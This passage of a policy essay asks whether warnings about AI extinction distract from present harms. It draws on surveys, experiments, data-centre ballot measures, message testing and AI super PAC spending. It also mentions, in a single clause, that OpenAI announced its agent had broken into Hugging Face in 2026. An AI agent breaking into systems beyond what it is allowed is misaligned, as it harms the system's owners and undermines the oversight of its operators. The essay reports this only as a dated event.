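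The replies are persuasive about causation but weaker on whether any attention was lost. Newsom's veto shows that a politician can reject a bill about catastrophe, but the legislature had still spent months on it. The deepfake laws show that present harms got some attention, but not whether they would have got more if catastrophe had received less.

Later figures make large displacement in state legislatures hard to believe. In 2025 American states enacted about 66 laws on deepfakes and two on the safety of the most advanced models. Without those two, legislatures might have had time to pass a few more laws on deepfakes, but probably not many.

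Price (2023), a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, gives a different reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and argues that the more disastrous a danger would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. If so, the charge of distraction fails even if talk of extinction displaces something, because the time is well spent. In the notation above, Price defends a high v₁ without disputing d. This argument won't persuade a critic who thinks the probability of extinction is practically zero.

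### Signs of distraction in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from Erich Grunewald, who in late 2023 looked for signs that concern about extinction had drawn attention away from AI's present harms. Grunewald works on AI governance and disclosed that he is closer to the people who worry about extinction.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and elections. At the British summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence for the critics, but thought an international meeting would naturally choose global dangers and leave local ones to national governments.

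Grants to the critics' organisations rose. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work of this kind. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings about extinction spread, but the increases are hard to reconcile with a sudden shift of money away from present harms.

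Grunewald also used Google searches. General interest in AI could raise searches for both extinction and bias, so the analysis held it constant and estimated the separate effect of interest in extinction on searches for 14 topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. As interest in extinction rose, searches increased for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and fell for copyright (by 0.3 standard deviations) and "AI ethics" (by 0.1). The "AI ethics" result is more relevant because most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI, but it is tiny. The method also assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was untrue.

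None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Without them, grants to the Algorithmic Justice League might have grown eightfold instead of fourfold. Grunewald ended by doubting that the dispute was worth having, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about.

### Three experiments

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for opinions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

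Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second saw five about AI's present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

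Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

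| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
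| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few are likely to fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, just missed the usual threshold for significance. A critic could fairly cite it, since it would have looked like good evidence of distraction before the adjustment. But the third experiment, which used the same question with a larger sample, found a small rise. Together, the results suggest that a few headlines about extinction do little to change people's opinion of present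 harms, and that any effect is as likely to be an increase as a decrease.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the experiments support that qualified claim.

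The experiments can't support a much broader conclusion. Participants answered straight after reading, so the results don't show what months of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor or a committee chair has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier experiments to rank outcomes, which comes closer to a choice, but judged the distraction claim on the ratings. Their test also runs in only one direction, so it leaves open whether headlines about deepfakes make people care less about extinction, which campaigners such as ControlAI would want to know.

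### Hearing slots, front pages and grants

The experiments measured only public concern, which is the kind of attention least likely to be zero-sum. But Buolamwini's complaint was about resources and legislators. A voter can worry equally about bias and extinction even when the only hearing that month is about extinction.

The British summit shows how hard such displacement is to measure. It had four roundtables on risk, so each one about losing control of AI left one fewer for subjects such as discrimination, and displacement within the programme was one for one. But the government called the summit largely because ministers had become worried about the most advanced systems. Without that worry there might have been no summit, and compared with that outcome, present harms gained a roundtable, the one on democracy and civil rights.

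Congressional staff time raises the same difficulty, as does floor time, which is even less flexible. If catastrophic risk's share of staff work on AI bills rose to a quarter and the total stayed the same, other AI subjects would lose the equivalent of roughly seven to ten full-time posts. If the incidents of 2026 led offices to put more people on AI, subjects outside AI, such as veterans' pensions, would lose staff time instead.

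Grants are probably the least affected. The Ford and MacArthur foundations pay for much of the work on present harms, while funders such as Coefficient Giving pay for much of the work on catastrophe. Money moves between the two only if a foundation changes its priorities, and if Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI, it would more likely fund biosecurity or global health than research on biased algorithms.

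To test this for front pages, researchers could use Eisensee and Strömberg's method. They would need extinction stories whose timing has nothing to do with present harms, such as the resignation of a well-known researcher. They could then count articles on bias, surveillance and deepfakes in the following week and compare them with similar weeks without such a story. They could also check whether bills or investigations on those subjects stalled. The data exist, and the relief study suggests looking at borderline stories. Wrongful arrests by facial recognition will make the news even when superintelligence is in the headlines, but a new audit of hiring software might not.

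### Whether worries about AI reinforce each other

Some people reply to the critics that d is negative within AI, meaning that attention to one danger increases attention to the others. Some evidence supports this. Attention to unemployment rose with attention to Covid. The relief study found that a disaster was around 7% more likely to make the American news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, the opposite of what fatigue would cause. ControlAI's adviser García Martínez thought sexual deepfakes had made it easier to interest British lawmakers in the risk of extinction.

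Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, once made the distraction argument and has since said it was wrong. He separates the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws. He doesn't think the effect on coalitions has hurt the critics either, because campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, despite being reluctant to cooperate. California's law on advanced models suggests how that can happen. If the legislature writes a whistleblower protection broadly enough, it can help both an employee who has found a biased product and one who fears a dangerous one.

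The reinforcement may be weaker in legislation than in opinion. Two groups can share an audience and still want different bills, and a coalition has to choose which bill to push first. That choice could matter more because of what Weber calls the single action bias. People who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, as if that step had dealt with the worry. For example, Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, though doing all three would have protected them better.

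Nobody has tested whether legislatures behave this way over AI. By June 2026 the current Congress had passed one AI law, on intimate images. If its members react as the farmers did, that law could make them slower to pass another on dangerous models, even if voters stay just as worried about both problems.

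## When does attention fail to help, or do harm?

Nobody can direct public alarm about AI the way a foundation can direct the research it funds. A foundation that pays for research on dangerous AI models can choose the question, read the results and stop paying if the work goes badly. A campaign may help to frighten people about AI, but they decide for themselves what to be angry about and what to demand from politicians. The number of hearings and headlines can therefore rise while the chance of preventing a catastrophe falls, so they can't all be counted as gains.

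### Anger about data centres

In 2026 much of the American public's anger about AI was directed at data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 71% of Americans opposed one in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. By August, 75% of registered voters in a poll described by TechRadar (2026) were opposed.

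Pollsters word the question differently, so the best evidence that opposition to local data centers is rising comes from a survey that asked the same question twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition grew from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects in July 2026, up from 41% in 2025. Among people under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%.

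Concern about data centres, unlike concern about extinction, decided votes. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Texas, the new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on data centres (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits the issue with helping Democrats in key races.

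Data centre bans have little to do with how companies test their models or keep control of them. Four towns in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The bans keep the noise away, but a company can build in another county and train the same model there.

### Does that anger help with catastrophic risk?

The Annenberg survey gives the most direct evidence on whether opposition to data centres spreads to other worries about AI. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of people who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. There was no clear change in the share who expected AI to be bad for the country, which was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer. So the growing opposition didn't bring wider demand for regulation. It didn't reduce that demand either, much as worry about one danger of AI didn't replace worry about another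 in the headline experiments. The survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the summer's incidents changed this.

Opponents' stated reasons are mostly local. When Gallup asked them why they were opposed, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and about as many mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

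*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people latch onto such reasons, but that the real cause is distrust of AI, technology companies and big money. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of 3,200 adults, offers some support for this. When opponents explained their view in their own words, they most often mentioned water, resources and the environment. But when the survey listed five possible influences on their view, including AI development, nearly 80% said that all five had played a part. It is easier to agree that something on a list mattered than to think of it unprompted, so this doesn't show that AI mattered much.

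Even if people oppose data centres for local reasons, campaigners might be able to use their anger. Karpf, in *The Data Center Bankshot*, calls data centres "a perfectly functional vehicle" for discontent with AI at a time when people have little hope of being heard in Washington. An opinion article in The Guardian (2026) treats blocking them as leverage for AI safety rules, and points to a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) applaud the local campaigns but fear that the focus on buildings hides the power of the companies that own them.

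Leverage helps only if the people who have it ask for something that reduces the risk. A county council can refuse planning permission, but it has no authority over how a laboratory in San Francisco tests its models. Its voters mostly want low bills and quiet, so companies could buy off much of the opposition without making AI any safer. Most Americans in both parties support making data centres pay for upgrades to the grid, according to Labow. In the Virginia survey, the median person who didn't support a local data centre would have switched for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million.

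Data-centre builders couldn't escape a national moratorium by moving to the next county, so it might slow the training of more powerful models. Whether that reduces the risk depends on how much of the work would move abroad. Meanwhile, the debate over data centres takes up legislators' time, and politicians who won on the issue in November will be expected to deal with it first.

### Which messages move people?

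If electricity bills get people to vote and extinction doesn't, campaigners may be tempted to talk about nearer dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

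Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed a random four of the messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A message scored well if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. Jobs came first and children second, weapons of mass destruction got a modest score, and existential risk came last.

The test compares the 18 messages only with each other, not with a group that saw none of them, so it doesn't show how much any message raised concern or willingness to act. Even a theme's first or last place doesn't show whether its messages made people readier to sign a petition.

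The wording of a single message can also change a theme's score a good deal. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, did very badly. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. The result for existential risk also depends on just three messages. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

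Many people worry about losing control of AI, despite the low score. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% do, and in their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Since the three worries are about equally common, the test probably shows which arguments people find persuasive rather than which dangers they fear. Even persuasive arguments may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

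Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, are campaigning as well as measuring. Before presenting any results, the paper says that the public must be mobilised, and the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* says this strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". People who plan such campaigns have an interest in finding a message that works. Trippenbach and colleagues had less reason to want messages about existential risk to rank poorly, since they say warnings of mortal danger moved them. This makes their ranking more believable than the promise of regulatory change, which they didn't test.

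Their strategy also has the same problem as the data-centre campaigns. A voter who fears for her job may demand retraining or a tax on automation, and a politician can grant either without doing anything about dangerous models. Campaigners would need to tie the popular demand to one that reduces catastrophic risk, such as by seeking a law on chatbots and children that also requires companies to report serious failures of any kind.

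### Money for and against regulation

Attention can also provoke opposition. In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NOTUS (2026) reports that the network and its affiliated non-profits raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state rules on AI and punishing lawmakers who push them. The industry was therefore reacting partly to state legislators' growing interest in AI.

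Its money also provoked a reaction. Months later another network, Public First, formed to counter it and support stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the midterm campaign (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Groups that favour safety and groups that favour the industry spent roughly similar amounts, at least until the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June the safety groups had spent nearly $28 million and the industry groups $22 million. In July, Citation Needed's tracker showed the industry side ahead, with $24.7 million from Leading the Future's network and $20.8 million from Public First's.

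The money had little visible effect on who won. The largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state law on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

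These results don't prove that the money backfired. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans whom the networks supported would probably have lost anyway. The networks also avoided most of the races they might have changed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Spending on safe seats earns goodwill and a high win rate but changes few outcomes.

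Election results can't show whether fear of a super PAC kept politicians from proposing bills. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from fear of its super PACs, and that their defeats this year have weakened it. Leading the Future copied their model, so its losses should also make legislators less afraid of it, though it still has just over $20 million. A better test would be whether the states that were drafting laws on frontier models when Leading the Future launched went on to pass fewer of them than expected.

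### What happens if the warnings seem wrong?

In 2023 some people who worked on AI risk worried that their warnings had succeeded too early. Famous scientists and company heads had signed statements about extinction, and political leaders had risked some of their reputation by taking the subject seriously. If AI that could threaten humanity was more than ten years away, the public would see useful products and some ordinary harms for years, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the alarm might look silly, and leaders who remembered the embarrassment would be harder to persuade as the real danger approached.

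The size of this cost depends on how likely people are to see signs of danger in the meantime. Suppose that what matters most is how receptive governments are in the critical later period, and call that 1 if nobody warns them early. Early warnings raise it to 2 if something alarming happens in between, and cut it to 0.5 if nothing does. If q is the chance of something alarming, then

expected receptiveness = 2q + 0.5(1 − q)

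This is greater than 1 when q is above 1/3. The figures are made up, but they show that early warnings can be worth giving even if they will probably look wrong for a while.

An early reply was that q is close to 1, because AI would keep doing impressive and disturbing things even if the most dangerous systems took decades to arrive. Few people would then conclude there had been nothing to worry about. Others doubted this, because people who enjoy a product and see no disaster may decide that the pessimists nearly stopped something wonderful.

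Events since then mostly support the reply. Governments lost interest for a time, but changes of government explain that at least as well as failed predictions do. Interest returned after the incidents of 2026, and people who had given warnings in 2023 did not look foolish that autumn.

This doesn't settle the matter, because 2028 hasn't arrived and the argument is about a world where the worst dangers are still far off. Vague warnings are also hard to disprove. *AI 2027*, the essay Vance read, has a year in its title and may lose credibility sooner than the undated one-sentence statement of 2023.

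The people who urged caution in 2023 also advised campaigners to admit how uncertain the timing was, and to cooperate with critics who cared about AI's present harms, since those critics might look right within five years. That advice has proved sound, and the laws that states have passed since then are mostly about such harms. One sceptic in the 2023 discussion also expected a backlash over jobs and misinformation that would limit the use of AI without making the systems safer. The votes on data centres fit that prediction fairly well, though voters mainly complained about other things.

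### Can alarm start a race?

Anyone who warns that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity is also saying that it could become extremely powerful. A government might remember only the power, not the danger, and try to build such AI before anyone else does.

Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built one, while Germany never came close. Szilard had wanted an American programme, but in 1945 he organised an unsuccessful petition to limit the bomb's use against Japan.

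The clearest example in AI is the founding of OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that "doomer" writing inspired Altman to found it. If so, early warnings about powerful AI helped create one of the companies now racing to build it. But other companies were already working on AI, so it is hard to say how much sooner OpenAI brought the danger.

The evidence about governments is weaker. The Trump administration has often justified its AI policies by the need for American dominance, but commercial interests and rivalry with China would explain that even without warnings about extinction. When Claude Mythos alarmed officials in spring 2026, they arranged to test companies' models before release, which was a cautious response, though it didn't slow anyone down.

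Whether alarm leads to racing probably depends on what people are alarmed about. A minister who thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it has a reason to hurry, but one who thinks nobody will be able to control it does not, since winning would be as bad as losing. Stories about AI that can hack power grids encourage the first belief, because they make AI sound like a weapon. ControlAI's briefings are about losing control, so they are less likely to encourage racing, but a lawmaker may still remember mainly that the technology is powerful.

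Voters don't seem to be pushing for an AI race. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans give similar priority to keeping AI under human control but disagree more about competing with other countries. In the Annenberg survey, people who expected AI to have a bad effect on American competition with China outnumbered those who expected a good one by 38 percentage points. The danger of racing therefore comes mainly from officials, investors and founders, so a campaign that privately briefs them about AI's power is more likely to encourage a race than one that worries the public.

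### Signed accounting

One way to avoid a misleading total is to count attention that favours reducing catastrophic risk separately from attention that opposes it, and to keep attention to related subjects, such as data centres, apart from both.

Suppose a state's legislators spend 100 hours one year promoting a bill on testing AI models and 20 hours opposing it. The next year, a campaign supports the bill, the industry campaigns against it, and data centres become a local issue.

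| Legislators' hours | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| For the bill | 100 | 200 |
| Against the bill | 20 | 190 |
| On data centres | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 120 | 690 |
| Net (for minus against) | 80 | 10 |

The total rises nearly sixfold while the net figure falls by seven-eighths. If the campaign caused all the changes on both sides, it added 1.7 hours against the bill for each extra hour in favour, and the campaigners would have done better not to run it.

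But the net figure can mislead too. A net of 10 could also describe a legislature in which one member spent 10 hours on the bill and nobody else noticed it. That bill would almost certainly fail, whereas one argued over for 390 hours might pass in a weaker form. A vote against a bill cancels a vote for it, but opposing hours and advertisements don't cancel supporting ones, because people learn even from an attack that the subject matters.

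The net figure for midterm spending varies with the source and with how the money is classified. Fortune's figures for June give a net of about $6 million in favour of safety, while Citation Needed's for July give nearly $4 million against it. Both count Public First's money as favourable, but Citation Needed notes that critics think Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit its own business. A donor who agrees with those critics might count some of that money against safety.

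In the Bores race, pro-safety spending exceeded opposing spending by about $6.9 million, yet Bores lost. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has reason to say so, but the $8.1 million of attacks plausibly drew attention to AI too. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have spent that money to replace one supporter of regulation with another.
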